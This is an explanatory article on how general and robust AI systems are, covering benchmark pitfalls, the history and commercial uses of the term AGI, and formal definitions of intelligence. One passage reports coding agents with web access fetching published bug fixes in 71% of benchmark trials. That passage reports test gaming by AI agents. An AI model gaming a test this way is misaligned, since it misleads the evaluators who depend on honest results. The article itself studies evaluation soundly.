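# How General and How Robust Are AI Systems? The Evidence, and How Claims of General Intelligence Are Assessed

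## What makes an AI system general, and what makes it robust?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about which people to compare it with, how many tasks count as "most", and how well a system has to do on them. OpenAI, Google and other large companies say they aim to build AGI, and they publish test scores with each new release. Readers need a few concepts to judge whether those scores show competence across many fields or only in the areas where the companies trained and tested their systems.

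A narrow AI system is competent only at the task, or small family of tasks, for which its makers built it. A chess program is the usual example. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but it could not write a recipe or play draughts. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, takes in text and produces text, so a user can give it a legal question, some broken code or a chess position and get an answer to each, though not necessarily a good one. Researchers say a system has a jagged profile when it performs far above human level in some fields and below it in others.

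Developers train a language model in two main stages. First, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the actual next words more probable. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that internet text records the results of human thinking, such as political argument, mathematical reasoning and recall of historical facts, so a model that predicts the text better also models those results better. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks that a program or a judge can score, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that has to pass a set of tests, and the procedure makes the steps of high-scoring attempts more likely.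 Scorable tasks cover a much narrower range than internet text does, which is one plausible source of the jaggedness in models' abilities.

### Breadth, robustness, reliability and transfer

Generality is the range of tasks a system can do competently. Robustness is how well its performance holds up when inputs or conditions change in ways that should not matter, such as when a question is reworded or a date is put in a different format. Reliability is how consistently the system succeeds when it repeats the same task. Transfer is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another, for example if training on code made a model better at logic puzzles.

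Robustness matters in practice because of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training and the conditions of use. For example, a driving system trained on dry roads faces a distribution shift when it first drives in snow. Transfer matters because it gives developers reason to expect a system to be competent in fields it wasn't trained on. A developer can make a system broad by training it on a hundred fields one at a time, but without transfer it will be competent only in those fields.

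A system can be general, reliable or robust without being all three, a distinction that is easily lost when people call systems "capable". A pocket calculator is narrow but entirely reliable. A language model may draft contracts, translate and write code, yet get the same request right one day and wrong the next. Reliability doesn't guarantee robustness either. A program with no randomness always gives the same answer to the same question, but it may fail when someone rewords the question.

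Papers use the terms "robustness" and "reliability" differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and metrics, separates robustness (success under perturbations) from reliability (consistency over time and repetitions). In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use "reliability" as the umbrella term for consistency, robustness, predictability (whether a system's stated confidence matches its success) and safety (how bad the failures are). They study agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, and their measures show why accuracy alone is not enough.

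To measure consistency, Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times, take the share of successful runs *p*, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average the result over all tasks. An agent that always passes half of its tasks and always fails the other half scores 1, while an agent that passes every task half of the time scores 0, though both have an accuracy of 50%. Users of the first agent can learn which tasks to give it, while users of the second have to check everything. To measure robustness, they divide accuracy under altered conditions by the original accuracy and cap the result at 1. A system that falls from 90% to 45% gets 0.5, and a system that scores 40% both times gets 1, even though it is less accurate under both conditions. Robustness and accuracy should therefore be reported together.

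### What an average hides

Suppose that two systems attempt five kinds of task, with these invented success rates in percent:

| System | Contracts | Translation | Arithmetic | Programming | Scheduling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 90 | 85 | 75 | 50 | 0 | 60 |

Systems A and B would rank level in a table of averages. A law firm that only wants contracts should choose B. For a small business whose every job involves all five tasks, B would finish none of the jobs because it scores zero on one task. System A would finish about 8% of them if its successes on the five tasks are independent (0.6 to the fifth power), and few people would guess a figure that low from an average of 60. The average also doesn't show why B scored zero. B may be unable to plan a schedule, or it may be unable to open the calendar file.

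Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, uses the term "compensability" for the underlying question of whether a gain on one component may offset a failure on another. It may in a descriptive index, but not when the intended use has a bottleneck. In Reynolds's example of legal research, a high quantitative score doesn't make up for an untraceable citation. Offsetting scores also raises the prior question of whether ten points in translation are equivalent to ten points in arithmetic.

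Averages can mislead about robustness in the same way. In a perturbation test, researchers alter known questions to see whether a system's score changes. If the score rises by 20 points on one question and falls by 20 on another, the average doesn't change and the system looks stable. Reynolds reports this pattern in a dataset that adds irrelevant context to benchmark questions. The typical net change was under one percentage point, but scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven points on average. This evidence comes from a single dataset with related models, so it doesn't establish how common the pattern is.

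### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and broke each one down into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning and the task is to solve grade-school word problems. The metric is exact match, so the evaluator sends each problem to the model, extracts the final answer from its output, and reports the percentage of answers that are identical to those in the answer key. The claim is whatever the evaluator then concludes about reasoning.

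Every step of benchmarking involves judgement. A right answer in the wrong format may count as a failure. The choice of questions also affects what a score can show. Bean and colleagues note that examiners pick numbers that make the arithmetic easy when calculators aren't allowed, so success on such an exam would not predict success with larger numbers. Only 16% of the benchmarks in their review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Benchmarks also become saturated over time, meaning that scores are so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates one system from another.

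**Contamination** is the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data. It makes a test of reasoning at least partly a test of recall. Bean and colleagues think it is likely even when developers act in good faith. They also describe a slower version of the same problem, in which years of effort to raise one score leave only the methods that happen to suit that test. The standard remedy is a held-out test, whose questions the testers keep away from developers and out of the training data. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), recommends both held-out tasks and an independent audit of the results.

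Keeping answers out of the training data doesn't help if the system can look them up during the test. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested coding agents on real software faults whose repairs are public. When the agents had web access, those using DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published repair in 71% of their trials. Liu and Han discarded those runs and removed the agents' network access.

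**The harness** is the software around a model that supplies prompts, tools and memory during a task. Evaluators can test a model by itself, by sending it a question and reading the reply, or test it with a harness. The harness may let the model run code or search files, prompt it to try again after an error, and trim the conversation when it grows too long. Publications often list the score for the model and harness together under the model's name alone.

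Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks, the harness often affects scores more than the choice among models of comparable strength. Their main example is a software repair test on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in another, while six leading models in the standard harness differed by only 4.9 points. Liu and Han object that nearly all such comparisons rest on one run each. They tested seven models in three widely used harnesses and also reran the same combinations unchanged. On the hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of about 13% of tasks at the median, and rerunning the same combination altered about the same share.

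The rerun provides the control that the leaderboard figures lack, and it makes it hard to argue that harnesses generally matter more than models. The harness still matters, though. One of Liu and Han's harnesses trailed its rivals by 8 to 9 points with one model and led a rival by 14 points with another. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific workflows, also found that the harness's effect depends on the model. Liu and Han also cite a comparison in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter connecting it to the benchmark and 73.4% with the full adapter. A score therefore measures a model and harness together, whichever side is right about how large the harness's effect typically is.

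Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, because companies often keep the parts secret and people use the system as a whole. They concede that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on the software around it, which is like rating a person as more intelligent because they were given a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. For example, a test of memory for historical events becomes a test of searching when the model can search the web.

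**The human baseline** is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks, and the phrase "human-level" has no definite meaning without one. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, object that the group is often whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or online crowdworkers. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in experimental research, instead uses the best human attempt at each task, drawn from 24 people with relevant research experience who were paid to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours. A system could comfortably beat the representative adults and lose to the experts, and either result could be reported as a comparison with humans.

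A human baseline depends as much on the conditions participants work under as on who they are. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) let its two human participants use an AI coding assistant, so its baseline describes people working with AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard, warns that a poorly elicited human sample can set the bar artificially low, and it asks evaluators to state how much time and what resources participants had. Some evaluators instead measure a system's time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, commonly 50%. Task length is the time skilled people need, so the result still depends on whom the evaluators timed.

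### From a test score to general intelligence

Headlines about AI tend to merge claims about a system's score, ability and generality. For example, a score of 90% on a mathematics test may be presented as evidence that the system can do mathematics, or even that it is generally intelligent. The claim about ability needs evidence beyond the score, and the claim about general intelligence needs evidence beyond mathematical ability.

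The score claim needs only an honest record of the test, including the harness and the number of runs. The ability claim also needs evidence that the test measures the ability it is named for, a property psychologists call construct validity. Kearns observes that AI researchers often skip this step and report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that the problem starts earlier, when researchers go straight from a broad concept to a measuring instrument without spelling out what the concept covers. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered evidence that their benchmark was valid. They judged GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but less clearly a measure of "logical reasoning".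 A low score may also misrepresent a system's ability if the harness is badly fitted or the answer format is too strict.

Reynolds argues that passing many tests in many fields does not establish that a system is general. Success in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning is consistent with a general capability, but also with the system doing well on familiar question formats, on short tasks, or on material close to its training data. All of these hypotheses predict the same scores on the tests already taken. A change of format or a much longer task could distinguish them, but adding a fifth field in the same format would not.

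A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. Researchers have found a strong one among language models, much as psychologists did among people, but this doesn't by itself show that the models are general. Kearns's analysis suggests that the dominant factor in such data may largely be a proxy for model size. A more basic problem is that a general factor describes how systems differ from one another. A task that every system fails produces no differences, so the factor can be strong even when all the systems share a gap.

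## How did the term "AGI" come into use?

Researchers were trying to build machines with general intelligence for about forty years before anyone called the goal AGI. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy et al. (1955) proposed that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. They conjectured that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. They thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these in one summer.

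The roboticist Brooks (2018) thinks human-level intelligence was the goal that attracted most AI researchers for the field's first sixty years. Some expected it soon. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. But most of the programs that worked did one job. Nilsson (1995), in *Eye on the Prize*, forecast a return to programs of "general, humanlike competence", which would use specialised programs as tools, much as people do. This was two years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, so dissatisfaction with narrow AI is older than both that match and the term AGI.

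People who wanted to name the larger goal had two labels, "human-level AI" and "strong AI". "Strong AI" was ambiguous. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used it for roughly what AGI means now, while the philosopher John Searle had used it for the claim that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. These meanings differ because a machine could do every job a person can do without settling whether it has a mind.

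### Gubrud's paper of 1997

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about war written for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed building of products molecule by molecule, using tiny machines that could also copy themselves. Gubrud argued that this technology, or a military production system fully automated by advanced AI, would make a confrontation between roughly equal powers unstable. If a country's factories double in number with each round of copying, a rival that starts one round late has about half as many weapons, so each side would feel pressure to start first.

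AI mattered to this argument because human labour limits how fast countries can arm. People get tired, make mistakes and resist "being herded into senseless wars", as Gubrud put it, and a war machine that ran itself would have none of these limits. He defined advanced AGI as AI systems that meet three conditions:

- They rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed.
- They can acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge.
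- They are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence.

His examples were running a mine or a factory, piloting an aircraft, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. He judged systems by whether they could replace people, and didn't require them to be conscious, to be modelled on the brain, or to have any ability that their work didn't call for. He also expected real systems to be only roughly humanlike and to develop in unexpected forms, which is close to what researchers now call a jagged profile.

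Burnell and colleagues quote this definition without the words "industrial or military" before "operations", so a reader would not guess that the term first appeared in a warning about an arms race.

### A title for a book

The phrase came into wider use through a second, independent coinage. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on building machines with broad, human-level abilities, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that he knew this title was too provocative, since narrow AI is also real AI in its own way. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, says he didn't love the phrase but came to think it was better than the alternatives.

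He objected to "strong AI" partly because Searle had used the term with a different meaning. Its opposite, "weak AI", also seemed to him needlessly insulting to the makers of existing systems, and an odd description of a chess program as strong as Deep Blue. The new phrase also echoed psychology, where "general intelligence" is a common name for the general factor.

Accounts of the naming differ:

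- **The year.** Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg himself, date his suggestion to 2001. Goertzel's blog post has "2002 or so".
- **The person.** Goertzel credited Legg alone in 2011 and 2013. In a later podcast interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, he said it was either Legg or Peter Voss, another AI researcher, and that both men may think they invented the term. Voss told InTechnology, a podcast from Intel, that he, Goertzel and Legg chose the title together in 2002. DeepMind, in *The road to AGI* (2022), called Legg the man who coined the phrase.
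- **The book.** Goertzel and Voss both say it came out in 2005, while Burnell and colleagues cite it as a work of 2007.

All of these accounts are recollections from years later, and the emails would be better evidence. The accounts agree that the phrase came from a private discussion about this book. Goertzel names Legg in his two earliest versions, so Legg is the most likely person to have suggested it, though he was not the first to use the words.

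Goertzel learned about Gubrud's paper only after the book was out. He wrote in a blog post that the two men met at the second AGI conference in 2010, but later said in a 2013 interview that they met at AGI-09 in the Washington area. The second conference took place in Arlington, Virginia, in 2009, so the account in the interview is probably correct. Burnell and colleagues say that Legg didn't know of Gubrud's work either when he suggested the term.

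### What the name was a protest against

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that the term became popular among researchers who felt in the late 1990s and early 2000s that their colleagues were focusing too much on single tasks, such as games, and neglecting the goal of building broadly capable machines. Nilsson made much the same complaint in an article at the time, which supports her account.

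Voss gives a reason why success at games didn't impress this group. In his view, the intelligence in Deep Blue belonged to the engineers who worked out how to make a computer play good chess. A machine with general intelligence would have to learn such skills by itself, and he thought the ability to learn mattered more than how much a system knew. The book's definition, as Burnell and colleagues quote it, also emphasizes learning. It requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, and the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts and to learn to solve problems that the system didn't know about when its makers created it.

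Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI research at the time and now teaches ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Germany, told Scientific American that the term AGI was "a pejorative". She thinks the distinction arbitrarily split the field into people doing meaningful work and people supposedly wasting their time on limited aims. She also points out that many of those aims, including game-playing, later helped to advance machine intelligence.

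Goertzel also had doubts about the name. "General" troubled him because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than others, so none can be completely general, and it is more useful to compare how general they are. He thought "intelligence" was poorly defined too, and pointed to a paper by Legg and Marcus Hutter that collected more than 70 definitions.

### From a workshop to OpenAI's Charter

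Goertzel told Muehlhauser that one of his main goals was to make it easier to attract money and volunteers for his own projects. From 2005 he worked with Bruce Klein, a futurist interested mainly in human immortality. Goertzel had persuaded Klein that AGI could solve the biology of ageing. Klein struggled to find investors for the research and decided it would help to raise the profile of AGI first. In 2006 the two men held a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, and paid for it themselves so that researchers could attend for free.

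At the workshop, Goertzel realised how many AI researchers had ambitions of this kind but kept quiet about them for fear of damaging their reputations. The first full conference was held at the University of Memphis in 2008, and the series has continued every year since. Goertzel thought earlier discussions of human-level AI had tended to tie the goal to one approach, such as logic, so he wanted the conferences to be neutral about methods and invited anyone whose aim was advanced AGI. This neutrality made the term easy to adopt, because researchers could say they were working on AGI without accepting any theory of how to build it. It also left the community without an agreed test for recognising AGI.

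The term then spread from this small community to large companies. Legg co-founded DeepMind, which is now part of Google, and the 2011 conference took place at Google's headquarters. In April 2018, OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of its mission and principles, which defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

OpenAI's definition is closer to Gubrud's than to the one in Goertzel's book. Like Gubrud, OpenAI asks whether a system can do people's work, and it leaves out both self-understanding and the ability to learn to solve unfamiliar problems. A system that can't transfer what it learns to new problems could therefore meet the Charter definition if its makers trained it for enough jobs one by one. OpenAI also doesn't specify whether "most" refers to occupations, hours of work or wages, and each would give a different threshold.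 That vagueness is acceptable in a mission statement, but OpenAI soon had a commercial contract that also used the term "AGI".

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. According to Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the principle behind this was that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. He points out that such an agreement needs something more concrete than the Charter definition.

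In December 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a more concrete definition of AGI in an undisclosed 2023 agreement. It said OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. Documents that OpenAI gave to investors put the sum at about $100 billion.

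This threshold has little to do with generality. A system that only traded shares would meet it if the trading were profitable enough, and a system that could do every job people do would miss it if competition forced OpenAI to sell its services at cost. The threshold also still required judgement, because the reported wording refers to the ability to generate the profits, so someone would have to decide whether a system could earn $100 billion that it had not yet earned.

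OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement on 28 October. It still left OpenAI to declare AGI, but required an independent panel of experts to verify the declaration. OpenAI listed this requirement among the changes, which implies that no such panel had a role before. An independent check makes sense because verified AGI would end OpenAI's revenue-share agreement with Microsoft, so OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. The announcement didn't name the panel's members or describe their criteria.

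The agreement also reduced what Microsoft could lose. Its rights to models and products would now last through 2032 and cover models made after AGI, with safety guardrails. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, it had to stay within limits on computing power that OpenAI described as far above what developers then used to train leading models.

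On 27 February 2026 the two companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it, remained the same. The statement did not give the definition, so outsiders still had only the 2024 report to go by and could not tell whether the profit threshold was in force.

Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI published new terms. The table compares them with those of October:

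| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of Microsoft's rights | Until AGI | None |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

OpenAI said the payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause is gone, and he notes that the technology news site The Verge reached the same conclusion. The passages he quotes from OpenAI don't say so outright, but the reading is sound because these terms are limited by calendar dates or a sum of money, and none of them depends on anyone declaring AGI.

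### From a research aim to a product milestone

The term's meaning also changed outside the contract. For one thing, it stopped including physical tasks. Minsky's machine would have greased a car, and a popular later test required a machine to walk into a stranger's home and make coffee. Mitchell told Scientific American that as robots continued to struggle with handling objects, common definitions narrowed to cognitive tasks, and then to what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. A company could therefore come closer to AGI without improving its systems, because the term now covered less.

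In another respect, the definition of AGI became stricter. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that many people now use the term to mean superintelligence, which is AI well beyond human ability, or consciousness. He treats the level of intelligence and its generality as separate dimensions. Judging by generality, he thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could attempt almost any task a user described. He and Peter Norvig of Stanford University had argued in 2023 that AGI was already here. Joscha Bach, another early member of the AGI community, replies that a truly intelligent system would not need the whole internet to learn what it knows.

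Because the definition was so loose, companies could apply the term to their products. In 2023 Microsoft researchers wrote of "sparks" of AGI in OpenAI's GPT-4, and in May 2024 OpenAI described the model it was training as a step on the "path to AGI". Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that AGI was little more than "a very good marketing slogan". She denies that general intelligence exists, in machines or in people, because different abilities can work against each other. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly. Her denial is contentious, but her point about marketing holds even if general intelligence is real, since a company can announce a step towards AGI without saying what would count as reaching it.

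Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has used the term "AGI" both for a target and for something too vague to date. In a 2024 interview, he said he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and that he and his interviewer would probably not agree even on the year it arrived. At the time, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft still required someone to say when AGI had arrived. In January 2025, Altman wrote that the company knew how to build AGI as people had "traditionally understood it", Science Friday reported. In September 2026, OpenAI suggested that AGI may have arrived or be imminent.

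## How has general intelligence been defined so that it can be measured?

Checking a claim that AGI has arrived requires knowing what to measure and what result would count. Since 2007, researchers have proposed definitions that come with a formula, a grid of levels or a battery of tests. They disagree about whether to compare machines with people and how to combine results on different tasks into a verdict.

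### Reward across all possible environments

Shane Legg wanted a definition of intelligence that made no reference to humans. He and Marcus Hutter collected about 70 definitions and drew from them the idea that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can reach its goals in many different environments. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) turned this idea into a formula.

An agent, in their sense, is anything that chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, earning a reward if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. A better agent keeps count of the results so that it can change its guess if the coins turn out to be biased. Almost any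 task fits this framework, including playing chess and writing a novel.

Legg and Hutter limit the total reward in any environment to 1. They then add up the agent's results over every environment that a computer could run:

intelligence = Σ 2^(−*K*) × *V*

Here *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and *K* is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The weights can't all be equal, because infinitely many equal weights don't add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. IQ tests depend on the same principle. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58.

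A toy case shows how the sum works. Suppose that only three environments exist, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, so their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A specialist earns the full reward in one environment and nothing in the other two. A generalist earns 0.6 in all three, so it scores 0.6 × 0.875 = 0.525. The specialist's score depends on which environment it is good at:

| Weight of the specialist's environment | Specialist | Generalist | Generalist's lead |
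|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.025 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.525 | 0.275 |
| 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.525 | 0.4 |

Reordering the weights changes the gap from 0.025 to 0.4, although both agents' abilities stay the same. It can also change which agent scores higher: a generalist that earned 0.55 everywhere would score about 0.48, which is below the specialist's score in the first row and above it in the other two.

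Deep Blue is an extreme specialist and would score low on the full formula. It earns little reward outside chess, and chess has a small weight because its rules take many bits to write down. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue would score below a very simple program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. They don't know how well a person would score, since much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the human senses.

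Nobody can calculate the sum exactly, partly because it covers infinitely many environments and partly because *K* cannot be computed. Finding *K* requires showing that no shorter program produces the same environment, but some shorter programs run forever, and no general method can distinguish these from programs that are merely slow. Legg and Hutter accept this because they were offering a definition, not a test. They compare it to the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which is useful even though no finite set of checks can prove that a sequence is random.

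Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a practical version of the measure. They generate random programs in a language with only eight symbols and use each program as an environment. Long programs are less likely to be generated, so the sampling itself gives simpler environments more weight. They also discard any program that exceeds 1,000 steps of computation in one round. They had to choose a language first, and that choice determines which environments count as simple. For example, problems about lists have short programs, and therefore large weights, in a language built around lists, while a language built around logical rules favors logic problems.

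The main objection to the definition is that it depends on a language, or more precisely on a reference computer. Changing the computer changes *K* by at most a fixed number of bits, but the formula uses *K* as an exponent, so a difference of only 10 bits can change a weight by a factor of 1,024.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, they can choose a reference computer that brings its score as close to the maximum as they like. They construct an environment that stops all rewards forever as soon as an agent departs from the chosen agent's behaviour, and then pick a reference computer that gives this environment most of the weight. Leike and Hutter call such computers unnatural, but they also report that nobody has managed to define a natural one. Because the definition is Hutter's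 own, the result is hard to dismiss as a misunderstanding of it.

Critics also reject the preference for simplicity itself. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine nearly the whole score, although almost all environments are more complex. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for weighting environments.

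### Efficiency in learning new skills

Legg and Hutter's formula counts rewards in full however the agent earns them. An agent could come close to the top score by looking up the best possible agent's early moves in a stored table, as Leike and Hutter note, though most people would call that memorisation rather than intelligence.

The AI researcher François Chollet's definition is meant to exclude this. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill is only the product of intelligence, and that developers can produce as much skill as they like by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, taking into account:

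- **Priors**, the knowledge that the system had at the start.
- **Experience**, the practice or data that it received.
- **Generalisation difficulty**, which is greater when the system has to cope with situations unlike those it practised on.

*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses general intelligence as the speed at which a system acquires skills, divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it needed. Suppose that two programs begin with no knowledge of a board game and reach the same standard, one after 100 games and the other after a million. The first has used its experience 10,000 times as efficiently. A third program that plays equally well without practice gets little credit if its programmers wrote the winning strategy into it.

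On this definition, generality is a matter of degree, because a more efficient learner can acquire a wider range of skills from the same experience. Chollet thinks any measure of intelligence has to specify its range of tasks, and he doesn't claim to cover all possible tasks. He proposes comparing general AI with people, using tests that assume similar starting knowledge. His ARC puzzles are an attempt to do this.

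The most direct objection is that people mean more by "intelligence" than learning efficiently. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that our whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. For example, a doctor who learned slowly for thirty years and now makes excellent diagnoses would score low on efficiency, though patients would have good reason to choose her. Employers who want to know what a system can do today would also need a separate measure of its skill.

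The ratio is also hard to apply to a large language model. A tester needs to know how much relevant experience the model has had, but the model was trained on an enormous quantity of text, and outsiders rarely know exactly what that text contains. A puzzle that looks new to the tester may closely resemble thousands of examples in the training data. This overlap, called contamination, is a bigger problem for Chollet's measure than for an ordinary test of skill, because experience is part of the formula.

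### Levels of performance and breadth

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed *Levels of AGI*, a framework that classifies systems by what they can do, regardless of how they do it. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) compares the framework to the standard levels of driving automation, which run from ordinary cars to fully self-driving ones. An evaluator places a system on a grid by its performance (how it compares with people on a given task) and its generality (the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen level of performance).

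Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, summarise the thresholds for the upper levels:

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 2, Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3, Expert | 90th percentile |
| 4, Virtuoso | 99th percentile |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans |

Level 0 means no AI, and Level 1, Emerging, covers systems that fall short of Competent. Each level has a narrow version and a general version. For example, DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo is a Virtuoso narrow system. To be Competent AGI, a system has to reach the 50th percentile on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The ability to act physically makes a system more general, but the framework doesn't require it.

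The grid avoids a single yes-or-no verdict and shows that a brilliant Go program isn't halfway to AGI. Its weakness is that ratings depend on performance on "most" tasks. Suppose one system reaches the 95th percentile on 45% of tasks and another reaches the 51st percentile on 55%. If "most" means more than half, only the second is Competent AGI, even though the first far outperforms it on nearly half of the tasks. An evaluator could reverse the result by adding a few tasks that suit the first system.

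Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the framework treats generality as binary, so a system is either narrow or general. *Defining AI Agents* reports that they instead propose five levels of generality, based on the number and diversity of tasks a system has mastered. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) makes a smaller change, adding a "broad" column between narrow and general for systems that handle complex tasks in several fields. Adding categories makes the gaps between them smaller, but evaluators still have to decide which tasks to count.

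Later papers disagree about how the original framework classified the systems of its time. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say it classed them as Emerging AGI, while *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that it classed them as Competent narrow AI and not as AGI at any level. Both accounts may be partly right, since a system can be Competent at certain tasks but only Emerging across the whole range.

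### Ten abilities from human intelligence tests

Psychologists have tested a wide range of human abilities for more than a century, so their work provides a list of what to measure. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses this list to define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its categories come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups mental abilities by which test scores tend to be high or low in the same people. Most major individual intelligence tests now follow this theory.

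Hendrycks and colleagues select ten broad abilities and give each a weight of 10%, so a system that passes every test gets an AGI score of 100%. They divide each ability into narrower ones. General knowledge, for example, has five parts worth 2% each: common sense, science, social science, history and culture. One common-sense question is what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. Anyone can administer the tests by hand and substitute better ones as they appear.

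They published results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. Each ability is worth up to 10 points:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
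| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

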